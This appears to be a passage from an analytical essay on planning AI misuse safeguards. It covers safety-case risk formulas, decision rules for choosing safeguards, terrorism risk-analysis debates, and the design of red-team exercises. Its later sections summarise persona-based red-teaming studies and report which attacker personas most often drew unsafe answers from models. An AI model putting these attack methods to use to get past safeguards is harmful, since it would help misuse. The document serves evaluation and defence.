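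A single developer's safeguards matter most for capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have, and against people who won't wait or can't run a model themselves. They matter much less against a skilled, patient adversary whose needs an open-weight model already meets.

Other developers' choices can raise the value of a safeguard as well as lower it. With the open-weight route available, the filter in the earlier example cuts the nihilistic adversary's expected harm from 100 to 60. If the developers of open-weight models had also kept that capability out of their releases, so that the next-best route was worth 5, the harm would have fallen to 9. Their restraint would have prevented another 51 units, but only because the first developer had a filter. The companies know that their safeguards depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action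 problem," and cite Google DeepMind's statement that its policy will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. If developers reason only from marginal risk, each can point to the others' models as the baseline and conclude that its own safeguards are pointless.

### Safety cases for misuse

A developer that wants to release a capable model has to combine these considerations into an argument that the risk is acceptable. Engineers in other industries call this a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Once the model is capable enough, the developer needs the second kind, an argument that safeguards will prevent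 the harm.

Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the second kind. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how much time each tester spends per successful request. Finally, the developer estimates how many attackers would spend that much time. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

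where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again without any model, and the difference is the risk that the release adds.

Safeguards lower p(t) because attackers must spend some of their time getting around them instead of working on the attack. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. In 80 of them, the attacker will spend 30 days and has a 1% chance of success with an unprotected model. In the other 20, the attacker will spend 180 days and has a 5% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.8 + 1, or 1.8 a year. The developer then adds safeguards that take up 20 of the first group's 30 days and 60 of the second group's 180. If the chances of success fall to 0.1% and 3%,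 the expected number of successes falls to 0.08 + 0.6, or 0.68 a year. The safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from the less committed group and 40% of the harm from the more committed one.

The adversary's goal therefore determines f(t). The developer can't estimate f(t) from the red team's results and has to ask experts how long attackers would keep going. Two developers with the same safeguards and test results could reach opposite conclusions if one assumed attackers who quit after a month and the other assumed attackers as persistent as Aum Shinrikyo.

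The model leaves out the usual forms of two of the three responses, exit and switching. Users can run out of time, which resembles exit, but they never decide after a refusal that the whole idea was a mistake. They also can't switch, so they make the same requests in the same order and take longer. Leaving out switching is reasonable if the developer wants to know only how much risk its own AI system adds, but the model then can't show how much the safeguards reduce the total danger. The number of attempts is also fixed, so the model can't represent people who start planning an attack only because a chatbot made the first steps easy.

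The example concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. This describes a lone nihilistic adversary fairly well, but it fits other adversaries much less well. A state or a well-funded political group has more money and expertise. A fame-seeker may act within days, whereas the developer in the example allows itself a month to respond when someone finds a way around the safeguards. In one simulation, the risk took three months to reach the unacceptable level. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

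The testers also differ from the adversary they imitate. In the example, the developer hires testers who are more skilled than the novices and pays them large sums for getting past the safeguards, which makes them profit-seekers. A tester who has already spent two weeks on a $20,000 prize may sensibly stop when someone who has given up his job and friends for the plan would continue. The testers' greater skill can compensate for some of this difference in persistence, but the developer has to estimate how much.

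Because the argument relies on so many estimates, outsiders have good reason to check it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own safety claims, and propose independent auditors with access to confidential information. An auditor reviewing this kind of safety case could start by asking whom the developer had in mind when it estimated how long an attacker would keep trying.

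## Choosing adversaries to test when their goals are uncertain

A developer may not know who will try to misuse its model, but it still has to decide which adversaries to test and which safeguards to pay for. It can plan for the worst adversary, weight several adversaries by how likely each one is, or model an attacker who sees the safeguards and responds to them. These methods can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the facts.

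### A choice between two safeguards

Suppose a developer can implement only one of two safeguards. Safeguard A combines prompt refusals and short account suspensions, which work well on people who lose interest quickly. Safeguard B restricts the model's most dangerous abilities to vetted customers. The table shows how much harm each prevents per attempt, after allowing for people who exit, switch or persist.

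| Safeguard | If the adversary is expressive | If the adversary is nihilistic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 180 |

Let q be the probability that an attempt comes from a nihilistic adversary. The average harm prevented is

A: 60(1 − q) + 10q = 60 − 50q

B: 5(1 − q) + 180q = 5 + 175q

B is better if q is above 55/225, or about 24%. If q is 10%, A prevents 55 units on average and B prevents 22.5. If q is 40%, A prevents 40 and B prevents 75.

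The developer therefore doesn't need a precise value for q. If every plausible estimate is below 10%, it should choose A, and a better estimate would waste money. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes the general point that information has no value if it can't change a decision, even when it makes predictions more accurate.

The true share of nihilistic adversaries is surely far below 24%, but 180 units may also be far too low for an attack that kills millions. If only 1 attempt in 10,000 came from a nihilistic adversary, B would have to prevent about 550,000 units of harm in that attempt to match A, over 9,000 times what A prevents in an attempt by an expressive adversary. The choice between A and B therefore depends as much on whether a catastrophe is that much worse than an ordinary attack as on how rare nihilistic adversaries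 are.

A developer that plans only for the worst adversary doesn't have to estimate q. It assumes that the adversary is nihilistic and chooses B. It should judge the worst case by how much harm could remain under each safeguard. If an expressive attempt would do 100 units of harm and a nihilistic one 300, A could leave as many as 290 units and B at most 120. Judging by guaranteed prevention would instead favor A, which always prevents at least 10 units, while B might prevent only 5.

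A third rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is how much more the best choice would have prevented. If the developer picks A and the adversary is nihilistic, the regret is 180 − 10, or 170. If the developer picks B and the adversary is expressive, the regret is 60 − 5, or 55, so a developer following this rule would pick B.

Minimizing regret is less extreme than planning for the worst adversary because it counts what is lost by neglecting the others. However, it ignores how likely each adversary is. The rule would still select B if 99% of attempts came from expressive adversaries, even though A would then prevent 59.5 units on average and B only 6.75.

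Adding an option can also change which safeguard the rule selects, even if nobody chooses the new option. Suppose the developer considers a safeguard C, which prevents 200 units if the adversary is expressive and none if the adversary is nihilistic. The largest regrets are now 170 for A, 195 for B and 180 for C, so the rule selects A, although nothing about A or B has changed. Regret is a useful check on a plan that relies heavily on one guess, but it shouldn't settle the choice alone.

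If the developer can divide its budget, it may not have to choose just one adversary. If protection is proportional to spending, spending about a quarter of the budget on A and the rest on B would reduce the largest regret from 55 to about 42.

### The National Research Council's criticism

Weighting adversaries by probability can mislead a planner who keeps the same probabilities after the defenses change. In 2008 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, said the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had made this kind of mistake. To assess the risk of terrorists releasing any of 28 biological agents, DHS had used an event tree, which breaks an attack into steps and gives each possible outcome a probability. Engineers use event trees for equipment failures and storms, which involve no choices by an adversary. DHS also used one for terrorists' decisions,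 with experts supplying the probabilities.

The Council objected that terrorists watch a country's defenses and adjust. It argued that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input." For example, suppose experts think terrorists have a 60% chance of choosing one agent and a 40% chance of choosing another, and either would kill 1,000 people. The government stockpiles a vaccine that would cut deaths from the first agent to 100. With fixed probabilities, expected deaths fall from 1,000 to 460. But if the terrorists learn about the vaccine and use the second agent instead, 1,000 people still die.

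DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when estimating the probabilities. That is a fair defense of the original numbers, but an estimate made before the government bought the vaccine can't show what terrorists will do afterwards, so the analysts would need a new one for every defense under consideration. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) treats this as a basic choice for the analyst, who can model terrorists' decisions either as uncertainties for the defender or as choices the attacker makes.

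The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three alternatives. One is a decision tree in which the terrorist always picks the branch with the greatest expected damage. Another uses game theory. The third is an optimization with three stages, in which the defender invests in defenses (d), the attacker sees them and chooses an attack (a), and the defender then limits the damage (m):

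minimize over d [ maximize over a [ minimize over m: harm(d, a, m) ] ]

The Council acknowledges that it is very conservative for the defender to prepare for the worst attack still available, but says "that is what good management does."

DHS's stronger objection was that these alternatives assume attackers know which choice will do the most damage. Even the US government can't always predict that after years of modeling. DHS argued that a model should use the consequences terrorists expect, which may differ greatly from the real ones. Aum Shinrikyo's experience supports this argument, since the group spent years on a biological program that failed. DHS added that terrorists' objectives are complex and hard to turn into a formula.

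### Attackers who respond to safeguards

An attacker-defender game addresses the Council's criticism by working out the attacker's best response to each defense. Suppose an AI developer has ten weeks of expert work to spend on making its model less helpful with three kinds of attack. Without that work, the attacks would cause 100, 60 and 20 units of harm. Each week spent on one kind of attack reduces its harm by 8 units. The table compares three ways to divide the ten weeks, first against an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible and then against one who cares only about the third kind of attack, perhaps because it would hurt a former employer.

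| Weeks spent on each kind | Harm by the first attacker | Harm by the second attacker | Average if 90% are like the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 60 | 20 | 24 |
| 7.5, 2.5, 0 | 40 | 20 | 22 |
| 6.25, 1.25, 2.5 | 50 | 0 | 5 |

In the first row, the developer directs all its effort against the most harmful attack, and the attacker switches to the second kind. The second row shows the best plan against an attacker who wants maximum harm, because it leaves the two worst attacks equally harmful, so he gains nothing by switching.

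The National Research Council argues that if a terrorist wants something other than maximum harm, the result can only be better for the defender than the model predicts. That is true here, since the second attacker does 20 units of harm and the developer planned for 40. But the plan does nothing to stop him. If nine in ten attackers are like him, the third plan reduces average harm from 22 to 5. A worst-case plan caps the harm, but it can be a poor use of the budget when most attackers aren't trying to do maximum harm.

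Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyzes this kind of problem in four settings. In the simplest, protecting one site does nothing for the others, as in the table. The second adds spending that protects every site, such as intelligence or border security. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is probably detecting dangerous users and reporting them to police. The third adds harm that nobody intends, such as a natural disease outbreak, so a defense that works against both attacks and accidents is worth more. In the fourth, the defender is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer, much as a developer is unsure of an adversary's goals.

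Defenders may also be wrong about what an attacker knows. In an example by Brown and Cox, an attacker will choose between two plans, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

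If the attacker knows only these odds, he will choose B, and the defender should protect heavily against B. That saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for splitting the budget. If an attacker with the same goal can first find out for certain whether B will work, he will try A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Protecting heavily against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000.

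This matters for AI because a chatbot can help an attacker compare his options before he commits to one. He can also learn which requests a model refuses by trying them, so developers should expect attackers to know a good deal about the safeguards. But better information doesn't always make an attacker more dangerous. If the attacker in the example could check both plans, he would sometimes learn that neither would work and might not attack.

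Published evaluations can also change what attackers do. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who reads the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look too hard. He chooses the third, so the attacks the experts ranked most likely never happen. A developer that publishes a ranked list of the threats it tests should consider how an attacker would use it.

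Real people don't always choose their best option. Liu, Di and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets*, use a "quantal response" model, in which attackers choose better options more often but not every time. In its usual form, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

where Uᵢ is the option's value to the attacker and λ measures how reliably he picks the better one. If two options are worth 10 and 8 and λ is 0.5, he chooses the first about 73% of the time. If λ is zero, he chooses at random. A low λ might suit an impulsive person and a high one a patient organization, although a developer would have to guess both numbers.

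Security agencies have used games of this general kind. Liu and colleagues list systems that planned random checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and random patrols for the US Coast Guard. Randomness helps because it leaves no fixed schedule for an attacker to learn. An AI developer could similarly select some accounts at random for closer review, so that nobody could be sure of avoiding review by staying below the threshold that triggers it.

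### Adversarial risk analysis

Standard game theory usually assumes each side knows what the other wants and believes. A version that handles uncertainty about the opponent allows several types of attacker, but still assumes both sides agree on how likely each type is. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call such shared knowledge unrealistic, because terrorists and governments try to hide this information.

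Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, advises only the defender. She writes down a range of things the attacker might want and believe, instead of a single best guess. A computer then draws thousands of imaginary attackers from those ranges and works out the best choice for each. The share who choose a particular attack becomes the defender's estimate of its probability. If attackers can see the defense, she repeats the process for every defense she is considering and chooses the defense d that maximizes

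Σₐ P(a | d) × V(d, a)

Here, P(a | d) is the share of imaginary attackers who choose attack a after seeing defense d, and V(d, a) is the value of the result to the defender. The probability of each attack is an output of the model, as the National Research Council wanted, but the attacker doesn't have to know everything or want to cause as much harm as possible.

In one example, the US government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and the terrorists can't see its decision. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces one class of attacker and a 20% chance that it faces another. In the simulation, 84% of the first class and 39% of the second try to hijack a plane, so the overall probability of an attempt is 75%. On a scale from 0 to 100, using marshals scores 74.0 for the government, compared with 45.9 for not using them.

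With the example's figures, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of a hijacking attempt is above about 31%, so the government should use them even if every attacker belongs to the second class. That is more useful to know than the exact estimate of 75%, because the inputs are rough guesses.

The method can become circular because, to predict the attacker, the defender may have to guess what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information and use a deliberately vague guess for the rest. If changing that guess changes the recommended defense, the defender needs better intelligence before relying on it.

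The method is easiest to apply to profit-seekers. Couce Vieira, Houmb and Rios Insua (2014) model a criminal group deciding whether to hack an offshore drilling rig in *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity*. They argue that such a group suits the method because it pursues money. The rig's owner can buy better protection, insurance or a forensic system that might identify the attackers, and the model accounts for how each option affects whether an attack is worthwhile. The figures are only meant to be plausible, but a company could replace many of them with real prices. Non-financial motives, such as a lonely young man's desire for the approval of an online forum, would be much harder to quantify.

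### Asking experts what terrorists want

Analysts have tried to fill this gap by asking people who study terrorists. In a 2010 article in *Risk Analysis*, Gregory Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt used published material and interviews with terrorism experts to build a structured list of al-Qaida's objectives. Heather Rosoff and Richard John had an expert stand in for a terrorist leader and judge possible attacks by the leader's values instead of the expert's own.

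This approach separates goals from predictions. An expert who says that a bombing is more likely than a cyberattack may be thinking about the group's skills, its aims or recent news. If the expert has to say how much the group values publicity, casualties and its own survival, other experts can challenge each judgment separately.

Small disagreements about how much a group values each of its goals can reverse a prediction of which attack it will choose. Suppose one attack scores 90 out of 100 for publicity and 20 for casualties, while another scores 40 and 80. An expert who thinks the group weights the two goals equally will predict the second attack, which scores 60 against 55 for the first. An expert who gives publicity a weight of 60% will predict the first, by 62 to 56. Few experts could claim to know which weight is right. Adversarial risk analysis handles this better than a single estimate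 because it uses a range of weights. If the experts' weights for publicity were spread evenly between 40% and 70%, each attack would be the predicted choice about half the time.

Experts who have read the same leaders' statements may also agree and still be wrong, especially if the leaders wrote them as propaganda. The approach works best for an organization with a long public record, like al-Qaida. It is less useful for a recruit whose reasons differ from his leader's, and of very little use for an attacker nobody had heard of. Interviews with former offenders and records of what they did after a setback are probably more informative about such people than another panel of experts.

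### Designing an exercise around a goal

Red-teaming can supply some of the numbers that these methods need. The National Research Council recommended it to DHS as a fairly cheap way to learn what decision makers had overlooked about their opponents. The council contrasted it with TOPOFF 3, then the largest US terrorism response exercise, whose organizers scripted the attacks. A scripted exercise tests how defenders respond but can't show what an attacker would choose. In a proper red-team exercise, each side has its own goals, resources and information, and decides what to do.

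Before testing an AI system, an evaluator can set what counts as success for each adversary, along with its budget, permitted alternatives and stopping rule. The table gives examples for one new chatbot. The testers would use harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous.

| Adversary | Success condition | Budget | Permitted alternatives | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking | Simulated income exceeds all costs over 200 attempts | $2,000, including wages | Any other model, victim or type of fraud | Stop when losses reach $500 |
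| Strategic-political | A workable plan against a target chosen in advance, with no harm to the group's supporters | Four people for three months | Other targets linked to the same decision; help from a specialist | Stop if a panel playing the supporters objects |
| Expressive | A panel playing the intended audience notices and remembers the result | Two evenings and a phone | Other chatbots; anything that would attract similar attention | Stop after two refusals in a row |
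| Nihilistic | The model keeps helping as the intended harm passes a set level | One person for six months | Anything, including open-weight models | Stop only when time runs out |

The evaluator should write these rules down before testing, because a tester who is close to success will be tempted to allow one more attempt. The numbers are assumptions, but stating them lets critics challenge them. A critic who thinks fame-seekers try for two weeks can ask the evaluator to change "two evenings" and rerun the test.

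Testers should also record when their adversary would have switched or quit, and continue anyway. One set of sessions can then represent several adversaries. Suppose testers succeed in 30 of 50 sessions, but in only 6 before meeting two refusals in a row. The success rate is 60% for someone who never gives up and 12% for someone who quits after two straight refusals. An evaluator could rescore old transcripts the same way. The GAO's investigators, for instance, kept going after every refusal, so their records might show how often someone less determined would have failed.

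When the rules call for a switch, the tester should actually try the alternative and record the time, money and extra skill the switch required, since these may be enough to stop some adversaries.

The National Research Council warned that red-teaming reveals weaknesses but doesn't directly show which defense is the better investment. An evaluator can partly solve this by running the same exercise once with safeguard A and once with safeguard B. Doing this for two adversaries gives the four figures needed for the choice at the start of this section. The evaluator can then calculate how high the probability that an adversary is nihilistic would have to be for B to be the better choice, but not the probability itself.

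Even well-designed exercises depend on testers playing the adversary. The Council said that red teams must be immersed in the enemy's "culture, tactics, and beliefs," and a software tester with a two-page briefing would find that hard. Former fraudsters might play profit-seekers well, but nobody should recruit people who want mass death. For the nihilistic adversary, the evaluator has to rely on long time limits and skilled testers instead of convincing role-play.

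### Persona-based red-teaming

A cheaper approach is to have an AI model play the adversary. In persona-based red-teaming, a program gives a model a description of an imaginary person and prompts it to write requests as that person would. This approach responds to a gap described in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), for which Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of test prompts. They found that this work tends to overlook who the user is and the context in which they use the model.

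Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaTeaming*, added personas to an existing program that repeatedly rewrites harmful requests. Two were experts with an agenda (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). The program could also invent new personas to suit each request. This first study tested only GPT-4o. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, repeated the comparison on six models from three companies. The table shows the share of requests that produced an unsafe answer.

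| Persona | One model, 2025 | Average of six models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21% |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% |

Personas can change the results. In the six-model study, the historical revisionist got an unsafe answer about two-thirds more often than the program did without a persona. But the ordinary users, who had seemed slightly more effective than no persona in the first study, were slightly less effective in the second. An evaluator who tried only the yoga instructor might have concluded that personas were useless.

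The 2026 study suggests that stated motives make attacks more successful, while details such as age, job and family make them more varied. Invented ordinary users produced the most varied requests of any group. The experiment can't separate the effect of motives from other differences between personas, which weakens it as evidence for including goals in adversary models. The expert personas had relevant skills as well as motives, and the study attributes much of the revisionist's success to how that persona reworded requests. A better test would give the same political strategist four different goals and change nothing else.

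Personas in these studies also don't behave like adversaries with goals. In the 2025 study, the persona changed how the attacker wrote, but not when it stopped or what counted as success. The program ran 200 rounds of ten rewrites with every persona, so the yoga instructor was as persistent as the political strategist, and no persona gave up or tried a competitor's model. An attack succeeded if another AI model judged the answer unsafe, whether or not the answer would have helped the persona get what they wanted.

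In *AutoRed* (2025), 49% of the personas that most often succeeded had a neutral attitude, 47% had a positive one and only 2% had a negative one. About half were advanced in their field. These results are a good reason not to test only with openly malicious personas. But they don't show that personas with a negative attitude are less effective, unless such personas made up more than 2% of all those tested.

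Personas may also help human testers. Deng and colleagues watched 11 professionals use a version of their tool that let them write their own personas. Ten wrote at least one about themselves. Testers writing in the first person were more reluctant to push toward harmful content than those writing about a fictional character. One said writing "I" felt "too close and I kept pulling back." Asking testers what they would do themselves may therefore make an adversary seem more hesitant than a real one would be, so an evaluator should have them write about someone else.

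### Whether capability tests are enough

Modeling adversaries' goals may seem unnecessary when those goals are so hard to observe. A skeptic could argue that the DHS assessment went wrong precisely because it relied on guesses about what terrorists would choose, and that adding more guesses about their values only hides the problem. The skeptic could add that a capability test measures what the model can actually do, and that if it shows the model can help with a dangerous task, the developer should add safeguards no matter who might ask.

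The skeptic is right in two extreme cases, when a model can't meaningfully help anyone and when a single success could kill millions. In the second case, the developer should test against the most capable and persistent adversary it can simulate.

Between those extremes, a capability test still requires guesses about the adversary, because someone has to decide how many attempts to allow, what tools to provide and when to stop. The test also can't show which of two safeguards is better, because with the same model, one can work better against one adversary and the other against a different adversary.

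Looking only at capability can also lead to guesswork. In 2006 testimony cited by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the director of the US National Counterproliferation Center said that the key questions were about the intentions and abilities of actual adversaries. He warned that a focus on technology alone can lead people to imagine "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality." Such a focus could also lead them to miss a simple attack that someone wants to carry out.

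A developer can limit how much its decision depends on uncertain goals by running the capability test first, then checking whether its choice of safeguard changes across the plausible range of adversaries. If A is better for every plausible value of q, the developer can build A without settling what terrorists value. If the plausible range of q runs from 5% to 50%, more evidence about goals could change the decision. Until the developer has that evidence, dividing the budget among adversaries is probably safer than spending it all on one.
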